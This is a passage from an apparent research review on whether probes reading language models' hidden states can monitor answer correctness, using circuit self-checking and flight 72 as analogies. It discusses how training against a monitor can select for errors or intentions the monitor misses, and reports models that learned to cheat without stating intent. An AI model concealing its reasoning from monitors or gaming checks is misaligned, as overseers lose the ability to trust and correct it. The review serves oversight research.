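Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that even the successful detections show introspection. To count as introspection, they argue, a report must depend on something in the hidden states that the input alone doesn't reveal, which they call privileged access. It must also come from a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". Using hidden states isn't enough, because a model also uses them to classify the sentiment of a review, which isn't usually called introspection.

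Singh and colleagues first re-examined the neurofeedback study by Li and colleagues, in which a model had to predict labels computed from its own activations on sentences about ordinary actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". For one set of labels, a simple classifier that saw only the initial word representations matched or beat the model. For another set, Singh and colleagues broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the sentences, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. The model in the original study could therefore have succeeded by reading the sentences, without monitoring its activations.

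Lindsey's injections satisfy privileged access because they change the activations, not the prompt. But an injected concept also makes the model's state unusual, and a model might report an injection whenever anything is odd. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials that left the activations alone but used the prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had roughly reproduced Lindsey's result, but they often labelled these prompts as injections. When given "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, but they don't claim that models can't introspect.

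A probe can work without any introspection by the model. But if the signal it reads comes from ordinary processing of the input, such as how familiar a question looks, someone who writes the input can change that signal without access to the model's internals. Developers also can't rely on the model's reports to show that its verdict has changed for the wrong reason.

Other researchers rate these abilities more highly. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) finds that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they would behave, though this is different from knowing whether an answer is right. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) argues that models can introspect better than they do by default, citing an experiment in which light fine-tuning taught models to detect up to 95.5% of injections with no false alarms.

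*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence most favourable to a monitor. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model usually answered that no concept had been injected, yet its intermediate layers showed clear signs of detection, which faded in the final layers. With a document in its context arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Tampering may therefore leave traces that a probe could find even when the model answers that there was none.

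### Why selection might find the gap

In all these experiments, a researcher deliberately changed the verdict. Critics expect training to change it without anyone intending to. Yudkowsky argues in a 2022 essay for MIRI that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts means partly selecting for better thoughts and "partially optimizing for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect". He was writing about detecting bad intentions, but the reasoning applies equally to a signal about correctness.

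Suppose the probe's reading is r = q + m, where q is the part due to correctness and m is everything else that affects it. Training that rewards r gives the same reward for a unit increase in either. But raising q on hard problems may require the model to learn new mathematics, while raising m may take only a small shift in its activations along one direction. In that case, training will tend to raise m.

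The same thing can happen without training. If a developer samples many answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest reading, some of the answers kept will be wrong ones with an unusually large m. This might explain why Clue's top-ranked solutions to graduate-level science questions were right slightly less often than randomly chosen ones.

Yudkowsky says that optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts is partly optimizing for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. His argument doesn't establish how large each effect is, which depends on the task, the probe and how strongly developers optimize against the probe. OpenAI found the second effect in written reasoning, where models it penalized for stating bad intentions learned to cheat without stating them.

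### Verification spread over many parts

Lee and colleagues' own results include evidence against the critics' view. They repeated the experiment on a 14-billion-parameter general reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, after showing it five worked CountDown puzzles. They had to loosen their definition of the heads that attend to the target, which gave 552 of the 1,920 heads. With these turned off, the model usually marked a correct answer as wrong and then corrected itself, as in "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Turning off a subset of 351 heads was more effective, but still mainly caused brief errors. Turning off only the heads that met the small model's stricter definition made the larger model fail outright in only 0.4% of cases and err briefly in another 25%.

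Verification in the larger model may therefore be spread over many parts, so that it still works when some are lost. The small model also depended less on its three crucial heads before its CountDown training. Lee and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing check and concentrated it in a few places. If so, the result with three heads applies more to narrowly trained models than to general ones.

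This reply is strongest against damage to individual parts. Cheng and colleagues shifted confidence in models more than twice as large by adding a single direction, without removing any heads. Many components can contribute to a verdict that ends up along one direction, and a push along that direction can change the verdict without disabling each component. The 14-billion-parameter model also made its corrections in later text, so a probe that read the hidden state at the first mark might still have reported the wrong verdict. Finally, CountDown puts the target in the prompt, while most other problems give a model nothing so simple to compare its answer with.

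Any instrument's reading can differ from what it measures, so the gap between a model's verdict and the facts can't be the whole objection. Someone can warm a thermometer's bulb without warming the room, but people still rely on thermometers because they know what disturbs them and because heating the room doesn't change how the thermometer works. Training a model, by contrast, can change both its answers and the hidden states that the probe was fitted to read.

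## The engineering view: a self-check is trustworthy only against stated faults

For more than half a century, engineers have built machines that check their own work, and they judge each check only against a stated list of faults. Mitra and McCluskey, in *Which Concurrent Error Detection Scheme to Choose*, characterize every self-checking scheme by the class of failures under which it preserves data integrity. A system preserves data integrity if it either produces the right output or signals an error when the output is wrong, so a machine that halts with an error message meets the standard.

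### How a circuit checks itself while it runs

Concurrent error detection means checking a circuit's outputs during normal use, not only in tests before delivery. It needs three parts. The function circuit turns an input i into an output f(i). A second circuit, the predictor, receives the same input and independently works out some property that f(i) should have. A comparator checks whether the actual output has that property and signals an error if it doesn't.

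The property can be the whole output, in which case the predictor is a second copy of the function. A simpler choice is parity, which is whether the number of 1s in a binary word is odd or even. Suppose an adder computes 5 + 6 = 11, which is 0101 + 0110 = 1011 in binary. The output has three 1s, so its parity is odd. The predictor can find this without computing the sum, because the parity of a sum equals the parity of all the 1s in the two inputs and the carries. Each input has two 1s, and there is one carry, into the leftmost position. That makes five 1s, so the predictor predicts odd parity.

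If a fault flips one bit of the output, 1011 might become 1111, or 15. That has four 1s, so the parity is even and the comparator signals an error. If a fault flips two bits, 1011 might become 1101, or 13. That has three 1s again, so the comparator signals no error even though 5 + 6 is not 13. Parity detects a fault if and only if it flips an odd number of bits.

A broken component can flip two output bits if both depend on it, and a single parity bit would miss that error. Designers who use a single parity bit therefore give each output bit its own gates, so that a single fault can reach only one bit. The guarantee depends on both the check and the circuit's layout, and it covers only single faults. Mitra and McCluskey simulated pairs of faults in eight small circuits, pairing each fault with the one that made detection hardest. Parity detected an average of 6% to 53% of the wrong outputs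 these pairs produced, depending on the circuit.

### Fault-secure, self-testing and totally self-checking

The formal definitions make the fault list explicit. Smith and Metze (1975), in a report on designing self-checking checkers, state these definitions in terms of codewords. A codeword is a word that obeys the code's rule, such as having an even number of 1s, including the parity bit.

A circuit is fault-secure if no fault in a prescribed set can make it produce an incorrect codeword for a valid input. Any wrong output from these faults is therefore a non-codeword, which a checker can detect. A circuit is self-testing if, for every fault in the set, at least one valid input makes it produce a non-codeword. A totally self-checking circuit has both properties.

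Fault security alone isn't enough, because a fault that doesn't affect the output by itself could go unnoticed until a second fault occurs. The two together might then produce an error that the code can't detect. In a self-testing circuit, the right input exposes the first fault. Engineers have to assume that this happens before the second fault occurs, and Smith and Metze state such an assumption explicitly. Their guarantees apply only to the faults they specify, which are wires stuck at 0 or 1, with all the stuck wires at the same value.

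When a system is too complex for proof, engineers estimate its coverage c, the share of faults that the check detects. If faults arise at a rate λ, undetected faults arise at the rate (1 − c)λ. A unit with 100 faults per million hours and a coverage of 99% has one undetected fault per million hours. Iyer, Patel and colleagues (1991), in *Fault-Tolerant Computing*, report that checks built into calculations on a parallel computer had a coverage of 90% to 95% and increased running time by 10% to 15%. Coverage is always measured on a particular set of faults and can be different for another set.

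### Why the checker needs a check

A comparator might have one output wire that carries 0 for a match and 1 for an error. If that wire sticks at 0, the comparator can no longer signal an error. The wire also carries 0 nearly all the time in a healthy system, so nobody would notice the fault until an error got through. Tamir and Sequin (1984), in *Design and Application of Self-Testing Comparators Implemented with MOS PLA's*, therefore require that faults inside the comparator show up during normal operation.

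The usual solution is a two-rail checker, which has two output wires. They carry opposite values, (0, 1) or (1, 0), when all is well and equal values, (0, 0) or (1, 1), when something is wrong. To compare two units that each produce two bits, call the first unit's bits x₁ and x₀. Invert the second unit's bits and call the results y₁ and y₀, so that each x is the opposite of its y whenever the units agree. The two outputs are

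c₁ = (x₁ AND x₀) OR (y₁ AND y₀)

c₀ = (x₁ AND y₀) OR (y₁ AND x₀).

If both units produce 10, then x₁x₀ is 10, y₁y₀ is 01, and the outputs (c₁, c₀) are (0, 1), which means agreement. If the second unit wrongly produces 00, then y₁y₀ is 11 and the outputs are (1, 1), which signals an error.

Now suppose the c₀ wire sticks at 0. The next time both units produce 10, the outputs are (0, 0), and the checker raises an alarm about itself. But if both units produce only 00 and 11, c₀ should be 0 anyway and the fault stays hidden. The abstract of *Fault secure property versus strongly code disjoint checkers* makes the general point that a checker can lose its self-testing property if its inputs don't exercise it. A hidden fault is dangerous because it can mask a later mismatch. With c₀ stuck at 0, a mismatch that should give (1, 1) gives (1, 0), which means agreement. Balasubramanian and Prasad (2010)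 point out that conventional two-rail checkers are no longer fault-secure when a mismatch coincides with an internal fault like this one.

### Telephone exchanges and mainframes

Telephone companies were some of the most demanding users of these methods. According to Iyer and colleagues, AT&T required its electronic switching systems to be out of service for less than two minutes a year, and it used self-checking circuits widely in its 3A processors. Self-checking circuits do not cover software bugs, and Iyer and colleagues also mention that one such bug had recently paralysed parts of AT&T's network.

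Stratus, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, put two processors on each board and compared their results. A disagreement shows that one of them is wrong but not which one, so the whole board becomes suspect. Stratus therefore used two such boards, so that one could carry on alone if the processors on the other disagreed.

IBM applied duplication inside a single chip. In *IBM's S/390 G5 Microprocessor Design*, Slegel and Averill (1999) explain that earlier IBM mainframes devoted 20% to 30% of their logic to detecting and recovering from errors, which slowed the processor and complicated its design. For the G4 and G5 chips, IBM duplicated the units that decode and execute instructions, and compared the two copies' signals on every clock cycle. After a mismatch, the chip discards the unfinished work, restores its last verified state and restarts, all within several thousand clock cycles. Mitra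 and McCluskey list the later G6 among the processors that used duplication.

The G5's designers describe its detection of transient errors, such as a bit that flips once, as "essentially 100%". They could aim that high because random physical disturbances seldom hit two copies in the same way at the same moment. The claim doesn't cover design mistakes, which both copies would share. The caches have no second copy on the chip and rely on parity and error-correcting codes instead, so even within one processor, the checks and the faults they cover vary by part.

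### Wrong data marked as valid on Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, suddenly pitched nose down at 37,000 feet. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated for three years and published its findings as *In-flight upset* (2011).

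The aircraft had three units that measured its airspeed, altitude and angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the air). Two minutes before the dive, one unit began to send brief wrong values, or spikes. Its processor was probably attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another. The unit correctly marked its inertial data, such as pitch, as invalid, but it continued to mark its air data, including the angle of attack, as valid.

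The unit had many built-in tests, and the ATSB found no evidence that any of them had malfunctioned. They just didn't test for this:

- The range test checked whether values were physically plausible, but it ran before the step at which the fault occurred. Most of the spikes were within the permitted range anyway.
- A transmission test sent a pattern of alternating 1s and 0s and read it back. It tested the transmitters and receivers, and never checked whether the processor had labelled real flight data correctly.
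- Another test compared the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch. It needed valid inertial data, so the unit's correct warning about that data would have switched this test off.
- A comparison with the other two units ran only during take-off.

The flight control computers ran their own check by comparing the three angle-of-attack values. If the first or second differed too much from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This handled single spikes well but failed when two spikes came 1.2 seconds apart. The computers then responded to the false angle by pushing the nose down.

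The manufacturer had estimated the unit's coverage during development by listing the ways each component could fail and working out whether a test would detect each failure. For the processor module, it calculated 6.34 detected and 0.10 undetected failures per million flight hours, or a coverage of about 98.5%. Coverage for the whole unit was 93.5%. Nobody had thought of frequent spikes, so the calculation counted them as neither detected nor undetected. A coverage figure of this kind measures how well the tests handle the failures on the list, not how complete the list is.

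The accident doesn't show that the engineers' method is worthless. The fault had occurred only three times in 128 million hours of operation, and the unit appeared to meet its specification for undetected failures. Once the fault was on the list, it became easier to handle. Airbus issued a new procedure, and when another Qantas A330 had the same fault that December, the crew switched off the faulty air data after 28 seconds and the aircraft didn't dive. Airbus later redesigned the flight control software. But the ATSB concluded that engineers can't rely on either past experience or component-by-component analysis to find dangerous scenarios, particularly in new and complex systems. That caution also applies to any list of faults written for a language model.

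### From circuits to probes

A model with a probe has rough counterparts to the parts of a self-checking circuit, but each differs in an important way.

| Self-checking circuit | Model with a probe | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Function circuit | The computation that produces the answer | Nobody designed its individual steps |
| Predictor | The information about correctness in the hidden states | It comes from the same computation as the answer |
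| Comparator | The probe's weights and alarm threshold | Right and wrong answers overlap |
| Prescribed fault set | The wrong answers used to fit and test the probe | They are a sample and not a list |
| Self-test in normal use | None, unless developers add one | A probe that stops working may go unnoticed |

The predictor is the most serious problem. In the adder, the prediction was useful because it didn't depend on the output. Suppose a designer saves hardware by letting the predictor reuse the adder's own carry signal, and that signal is wrongly 0. The adder now computes 5 + 6 = 0011, or 3, which has two 1s. The predictor counts two 1s in each input and no carry, so it predicts an even number of 1s. The parities match, and the comparator accepts the wrong answer. With its own carry circuit, the predictor would have predicted an odd number and caught the error. A probe has no circuit of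 its own for solving the problem. It reads hidden states that the model computed on the way to its answer, so if the model misreads the question, the mistake can affect both the answer and the probe's output.

There is also no rule that separates all right answers from all wrong ones. A hardware comparator with no faults never raises a false alarm, whereas the probes that Zhang and colleagues fitted to reasoning models misclassify some answers even when everything works normally. At best, a probe has a known catch rate and false-alarm rate, and both depend on the mix of errors in the test data. A model may drop a carry, misremember a date or skip a condition in the question, and a single AUROC doesn't show how well the probe detects each kind of error. Zhang and colleagues' probes scored unevenly across datasets, which shows how much the mix can matter.

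The last row of the table describes the same danger as the comparator wire stuck at 0. If an update to the model shifts its hidden states and the probe reads "verified" from then on, the monitor raises no alarm, just as it would if all the answers were right. Developers could guard against this by regularly feeding in answers they know to be wrong, which engineers call fault injection. But a test pattern can pass every time while the real data is corrupt, as the transmission test on flight 72 shows.

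An engineer could still qualify a probe for a narrow purpose. For example, they might claim that when one version of one model adds two three-digit numbers, the probe catches at least 90% of wrong hundreds digits and flags no more than 5% of right ones. (These percentages are invented.) Other people could test this claim, and it wouldn't cover history questions or the next version of the model. Most published probe results instead report performance on a benchmark, which describes the questions but not the kinds of error.

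### Hardware faults do not learn

Critics can object that the comparison with hardware leaves out the main danger. If training penalizes whatever the monitor flags, the errors that remain will increasingly be the ones it misses. In hardware, installing a checker doesn't make a wire stuck at 0 harder to detect, and cosmic rays flip bits regardless of which errors parity can catch. An engineer can therefore measure coverage before delivery and expect it to hold for as long as the parts and their environment stay the same.

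A change in the mix of errors can make a coverage figure badly wrong even if the probe stays the same. Suppose 90% of a model's wrong answers are careless slips, of which the probe catches 95%, and 10% are firm misconceptions, of which it catches 10%. Its coverage is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10, or 86.5%. Training against the probe then removes most of the slips, until they make up only 10% of the remaining errors. Coverage is now 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.10, or 18.5%. The model makes fewer mistakes than before, but anyone who still relies on the old figure will greatly overestimate the share of them that the probe catches.

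Engineers can account for faults that behave as if they were malicious by using a Byzantine fault model. It limits how many parts can be faulty but assumes nothing about how a faulty part behaves. The part may send plausible but false messages, send different messages to different recipients, or work normally until failing would do the most damage.

A simple case is a computer that takes the middle one of three sensor readings. If two good sensors read 2.1 and 2.3 degrees, the middle value is always between 2.1 and 2.3, whatever the third sensor sends and whenever it spikes, so no one has to predict how that sensor will fail. Flight 72 had two good units, which would have protected a computer that used this rule. The rule can still fail if two sensors fail in the same way, because the middle reading then comes from a faulty sensor.

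Protection is harder when the parts must reach agreement by exchanging messages. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, who named these faults in 1982, described generals who have to agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. In one example, there is a traitor among a commander and two lieutenants. The first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the second lieutenant reports that the order was "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. If loyal lieutenants always follow the commander's order, a treacherous commander can make one attack and the other retreat. No other rule solves the problem for three generals either. Tolerating f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals, unless they can sign their messages with signatures that no one can forge.

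So the objection is wrong if it means that engineers can only handle passive faults. But the Byzantine guarantee requires most of the parts to be sound, and a model with a probe doesn't meet that condition. The answer and the hidden states come from the same weights, so if training has changed those weights in a way that defeats the probe, the only independent part is faulty. Adding more probes doesn't help much because they all read the same hidden states, and running more copies of the model doesn't help because they share the same weights. The guarantee could apply only if the developers added checks that don't depend on the model, such as a calculator or separately built models, and most of these didn't fail together.

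Under the engineers' approach, the measured catch rate of a probe that reads its own model is therefore evidence only about that model and the kinds of error tested, and only as long as nothing has selected the model's errors for their ability to pass the probe. This condition belongs in the specification along with the list of faults.

### A conditional view among AI researchers

Some AI researchers have reached a similar position without starting from hardware. Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that works on interpretability, the study of what models compute internally. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda argues that current research won't produce highly reliable ways to monitor superintelligent systems, whether by looking inside them or by studying their behaviour. Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" could mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a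 catastrophe.

Nanda once believed interpretability was a realistic path to that level of reliability. The argument was that a deceptive model can easily say the right things but would struggle to fake its internal processes. Nanda now thinks this holds the two approaches to different standards, because interpretability tools make errors even when a model isn't trying to hide anything. The essay recommends a portfolio of imperfect safeguards, in which interpretability is useful because it can add a "de-correlated signal", one that doesn't fail in the same cases as the others.

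Nanda nonetheless called himself "a big convert to probes" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, and described them as a simple and boring technique that works. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he described the team's move from trying to understand models completely to methods that researchers can test on measurable, safety-related tasks.

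Nanda and the hardware engineers both accept imperfect checks, but the engineers require a list of faults with a coverage figure for each, while Nanda asks whether a probe adds something the other safeguards lack. Nanda's condition is more realistic for a system whose possible faults nobody can list, but it makes it harder to say in advance when the combined safeguards are good enough to rely on.

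## Does the signal follow correctness or the model's own opinion?

A probe can score well at separating right answers from wrong ones even if it detects only which answers the model believes. Models mostly believe their right answers and doubt at least some of their wrong ones, so the two properties usually go together in test data. Suppose a model, when asked, endorses 95% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If right and wrong answers are paired at random, the model endorses only the right answer in 57% of pairs and gives both answers the same verdict in another 41%. Ties count as half, so a probe that detects only the verdict has an AUROC of 0.57 + 0.41/2, or 0.775. Zhang and colleagues' probes on reasoning models scored in the same range, so scores like theirs don't show which property a probe detects.

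### Four kinds of answer

Only answers where correctness and the model's opinion disagree can show which one the signal follows. Lu sorted answers into four cells, shown here for the question "What is 14 × 14?"

| | Model endorses its answer | Model rejects its answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is correct** | A: "196", endorsed | B: "196", rejected |
| **Answer is wrong** | C: "197", endorsed | D: "197", rejected |

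Cell C is the study's own example. Cells A and D can't distinguish a signal for correctness from a signal for self-judgement, because both signals rank A above D. Cells B and C can, because a signal for correctness should rank B above C and a signal for self-judgement should do the reverse.

Lu tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on 5,549 math problems and 17,856 questions about which actor played a given film character. Each model answered every question eight times. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu picked one of each and asked the model whether each was correct. Lu kept the pair only if the model was at least 70% confident in both verdicts. Lu took the hidden states from the last token of each answer, before the request for a verdict.

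### Two directions from four averages

Let μ_A, μ_B, μ_C and μ_D be the average hidden states in the four cells. Lu computed one direction for self-judgement (SJ) and one for objective correctness (OC):

W_SJ = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2

W_OC = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2.

The first formula compares answers the model endorses with answers it rejects, holding correctness fixed. The second compares correct answers with wrong ones, holding the model's verdict fixed. Adding them gives μ_A − μ_D, the contrast between correct answers the model endorses and wrong answers it rejects. A probe trained on ordinary data mostly learns from this combined contrast.

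Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, the first depending on correctness and the second on the verdict. Let the group averages be A = (1, 2), B = (1, −2), C = (−1, 2) and D = (−1, −2). Then W_OC is (2, 0), W_SJ is (0, 4) and the mixture is (2, 4). The dot product with the mixture is 10 for A and −10 for D, so the probe looks excellent on ordinary answers. But the dot product is 6 for C and −6 for B, because the verdict affects the hidden state more than correctness does.

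Leaving the verdicts out of the training data doesn't solve the problem. If the model endorses 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, subtracting the average wrong answer from the average right answer gives the direction (2, 2.4). This calculation uses only correctness labels, but C still outscores B, 2.8 to −2.8.

### The test across subjects

Lu computed the directions on one subject and applied them to the B and C answers from the other, averaging the results over the middle and later layers. The self-judgement column gives the chance that a C answer outscores a B answer, and the correctness column gives the chance that a B answer outscores a C answer. Both values should be above 0.5 if the directions still measure self-judgement and correctness. The last column gives the chance that a C answer outscores a B answer on a direction fitted on correctness labels alone, so a value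 above 0.5 means that this direction ranks answers by the model's opinion.

| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Self-judgement direction | Correctness direction | Correctness labels alone: C above B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Math → films | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.722 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films → math | 0.670 | 0.368 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Math → films | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.794 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films → math | 0.572 | 0.434 | 0.567 |
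| Qwen2.5-14B | Math → films | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.721 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films → math | 0.781 | 0.215 | 0.788 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Math → films | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.874 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films → math | 0.776 | 0.441 | 0.686 |

The self-judgement direction scored above chance in all eight tests. The correctness direction scored below chance in all eight, ranking wrong but endorsed answers above correct but rejected ones, even though it was fitted only on correctness labels. The gap between the two directions remained after Lu adjusted for answer length and probability, and it was far larger than the gaps that random directions or shuffled labels produced. It also appeared on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions.

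The correctness direction did little better within a single subject. On new questions from the subject it was fitted on, it scored above chance in only one of eight cases, Llama on math, where it reached 0.693.

The transferred correctness direction does contain some information about correctness, despite its score of 0.167. Another of Lu's analyses used all four cells and compared answers to the same question. Along this direction, right answers scored about 0.2 to 0.45 standard deviations above wrong ones that had received the same verdict. Endorsed answers scored about 0.7 to 1.4 standard deviations above rejected ones that were equally correct. The model's opinion therefore has two to four times as much effect on an answer's score as correctness does, and the score follows the opinion when the two disagree.

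The direction was designed to average out the model's opinion, so it is odd that opinion still affects it. One possible reason is that a yes-or-no verdict leaves out how confident the model is. If a model is 99% sure of the right answers it endorses and 75% sure of the wrong answers it endorses, comparing the two groups still picks up a difference in confidence.

The study covers only questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and only confident verdicts. For OLMo, 362 of the 5,549 math problems qualified. The results therefore don't show how often B and C answers occur in normal use, and they leave out misconceptions so firm that the model gives the wrong answer all eight times. The directions are simple differences between averages, and a trained or non-linear probe might separate correctness from opinion better. Lu didn't push hidden states along the directions to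 see what changed, so the evidence is correlational. The models wrote only brief reasoning, so long chains of thought remain untested.

### Probes that beat the model's opinion on misconceptions

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) report results in *The Confidence Manifold* that seem to contradict this. They fitted probes to eleven models on TruthfulQA, using the hidden state at the last token of an answer. On the four models where they compared the probes with other methods, the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.94, while measures based on the models' output scored between 0.44 and 0.64. These measures included P(True), which is the model's own verdict, and the variation in meaning among several sampled answers.

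The probes had an advantage only on misconceptions. The next table compares P(True) for Qwen2-7B with a simple method that, like Clue, checks whether an answer's hidden state is closer to the average for right answers or the average for wrong ones. Cho and colleagues found that this method does about as well as a trained probe. SciQ contains science questions, FEVER contains factual claims to verify, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge.

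| Dataset | P(True) | Hidden-state averages |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.477 | 0.929 |
| SciQ | 0.952 | 0.967 |
| FEVER | 0.931 | 0.963 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.925 | 0.914 |

The TruthfulQA row is evidence that a probe can do more than read the model's opinion. P(True) ranks the wrong answer higher in about 52% of pairs, so a probe that copied the model's opinion would do no better than chance. The hidden-state method ranks the wrong answer higher in only 7%. If both figures describe the same pairs, the hidden-state method is right and the model's stated opinion is wrong in at least 45% of them.

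It's still unclear what the probe does detect. Cho and colleagues gave the models right and wrong answers from the dataset rather than having the models write their own. The right answers may differ from the wrong ones in ways unrelated to what a model knows. The researchers ruled out some simple cues. Answer length alone scored only 0.54, and the probe still worked on reworded answers. But rewording preserves other cues, such as whether an answer repeats a popular belief.

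Results for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, strengthen this worry. A probe on its hidden states scored 0.80 on TruthfulQA and 0.98 on HaluEval, a collection of true and invented answers, but only 0.58 on SciQ, a set of science questions. If GPT-2's hidden states barely separate right from wrong science answers, they probably don't encode which HaluEval answers are true. The HaluEval probe more likely learned differences in form between that dataset's true and false answers.

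Transfer between datasets was also poor. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. On HaluEval they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, which is below chance. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on several datasets and tested them on one they had left out, the average rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models.

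Joint training might have isolated a general signal for correctness, but the probes could equally have improved by reading the model's judgement of its own answers. On SciQ, FEVER and CommonsenseQA, Qwen2-7B's jointly trained probes averaged 0.905 and P(True) averaged 0.936, so a probe that read only the model's opinion could have done as well.

In a causal test by Cho and colleagues, pushing Qwen2-7B's hidden states one way along the probe's direction raised its error rate on TruthfulQA from 56% to 61%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 52%. Random directions had almost no effect. So the probe's direction influences the model's answers, but a direction that changed the model's opinion would do that too, and Cho and colleagues leave open what the probe's direction represents.

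### Balancing the labels

Another way to make probes more general is to remove misleading cues from the training data. If wrong answers tend to be longer, for example, a probe can learn length instead of correctness. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues, 2026) adds the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's own answers and trains the probe to predict whether the added word is accurate. The target is 1 for a right answer followed by "True" or a wrong answer followed by "False", and 0 otherwise. With equal numbers of all four combinations, every answer length appears equally often with 1 and with 0, so length alone doesn't help the probe predict the target.

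The researchers trained these probes on trivia questions, using three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and tested them on two other datasets without retraining. Their AUROC was 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval, where the models now wrote their own answers, and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. Conventional probes scored lower than these in five of the six comparisons, although they had done better on the original trivia questions for two of the three models. Small non-linear probes beat every linear probe in five of the six tests.

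Even with the balancing, a probe, especially a non-linear one, could guess correctness from length and then reverse its guess whenever the added word is "False". Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their probes might be doing something like this. The two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

Even perfect balancing would not separate correctness from the model's opinion of its own answer. If a model believes its wrong answer, its hidden states may represent the word "True" after that answer as accurate. A probe could then get most of its training examples right by detecting whether the model agrees with the added word. In the example at the start of this section, a signal that tracked only the model's opinion scored 0.775, and the transfer scores are all below that.

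These studies conflict less than they appear to. Cho and colleagues show that a probe's output can differ from the model's opinion on the probe's training dataset, while Lu shows that simple directions mostly follow opinion when applied to a new subject. Bhandari and colleagues show that better labels and non-linear probes improve transfer, but they don't test whether correctness or opinion is what transfers. None of the three studies ran jointly trained and non-linear probes on B and C answers from a new subject, which would determine which of the two these probes follow.

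### Uncertain is different from wrong

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked for separate signals of uncertainty and correctness in hidden states. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few active features drawn from a large set, and tested on four-option questions from MMLU. They measured uncertainty by how evenly a model spread its probability over the options, which is related to self-judgement but doesn't involve asking the model for a verdict.

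Among correct answers, 700 features in Llama-3.1-8B were more active when the model was uncertain. Another 255 were more active when the model was wrong, comparing only confident answers, and 102 met both conditions. The 255 features linked only to error predicted errors barely better than chance, even though they respond to the confident mistakes a monitor needs to catch. Switching them off one at a time hardly changed the model's accuracy.

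The features that responded to both error and uncertainty were much more useful. Just three of them, from one layer, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.787. A system that answered only when these three features indicated at least a 60% chance of being right would answer 53% of the questions and raise accuracy from 62% to 81%. But uncertainty measured from the output probabilities scored slightly higher, at 0.805. The useful hidden-state features here largely track doubt, so they don't detect confident mistakes.

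The feature categories are less firm than the counts suggest. When Patel and colleagues used a looser definition of "confident" and "uncertain", only 7.5% of the error-only features in Llama kept their label, and most of the others joined the mixed group. They also tested thousands of features without correcting for chance findings, so some of the error-only features may have been flukes. That would explain why these features predicted so little.

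### Mistakes that come from knowledge

A model may be confidently wrong because it has learned something about the subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Barack Obama and Chicago. If the two names often appear together in its training text, a model may correctly generate the statement that Obama studied in Chicago. The same association can lead it to generate the false statement that he was born there, when he was born in Honolulu. For a person it has learned nothing about, the model may produce a plausible city.

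To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for the parents, spouses and birth dates of thousands of people. They then blocked the flow of information from each person's name to the rest of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they classified the error as associated, meaning that it depended on what the model had learned about that person, and otherwise as unassociated. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

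Probes on Llama's hidden states separated right answers from unassociated errors with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93, but scored only 0.58 to 0.69 on associated errors. The AUROC for the probability of the answer's tokens fell from 0.86 on unassociated errors to 0.49 on associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the answer is true.

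The probes' low scores follow partly from how the study defined the groups, since it classed errors as "associated" if they depended on the name as strongly as right answers do. The low scores are still a practical problem, because associated errors made up 14% of all answers about the best-known people (about 29% of errors) and 1% of answers about the most obscure (about 1% of errors). The mistakes that are hardest to detect are therefore concentrated on familiar subjects, which people are also likely to ask about. The study covers only short factual answers, so a model that reasons at length might catch more of these mistakes.

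### What an honest mistake does to the monitor

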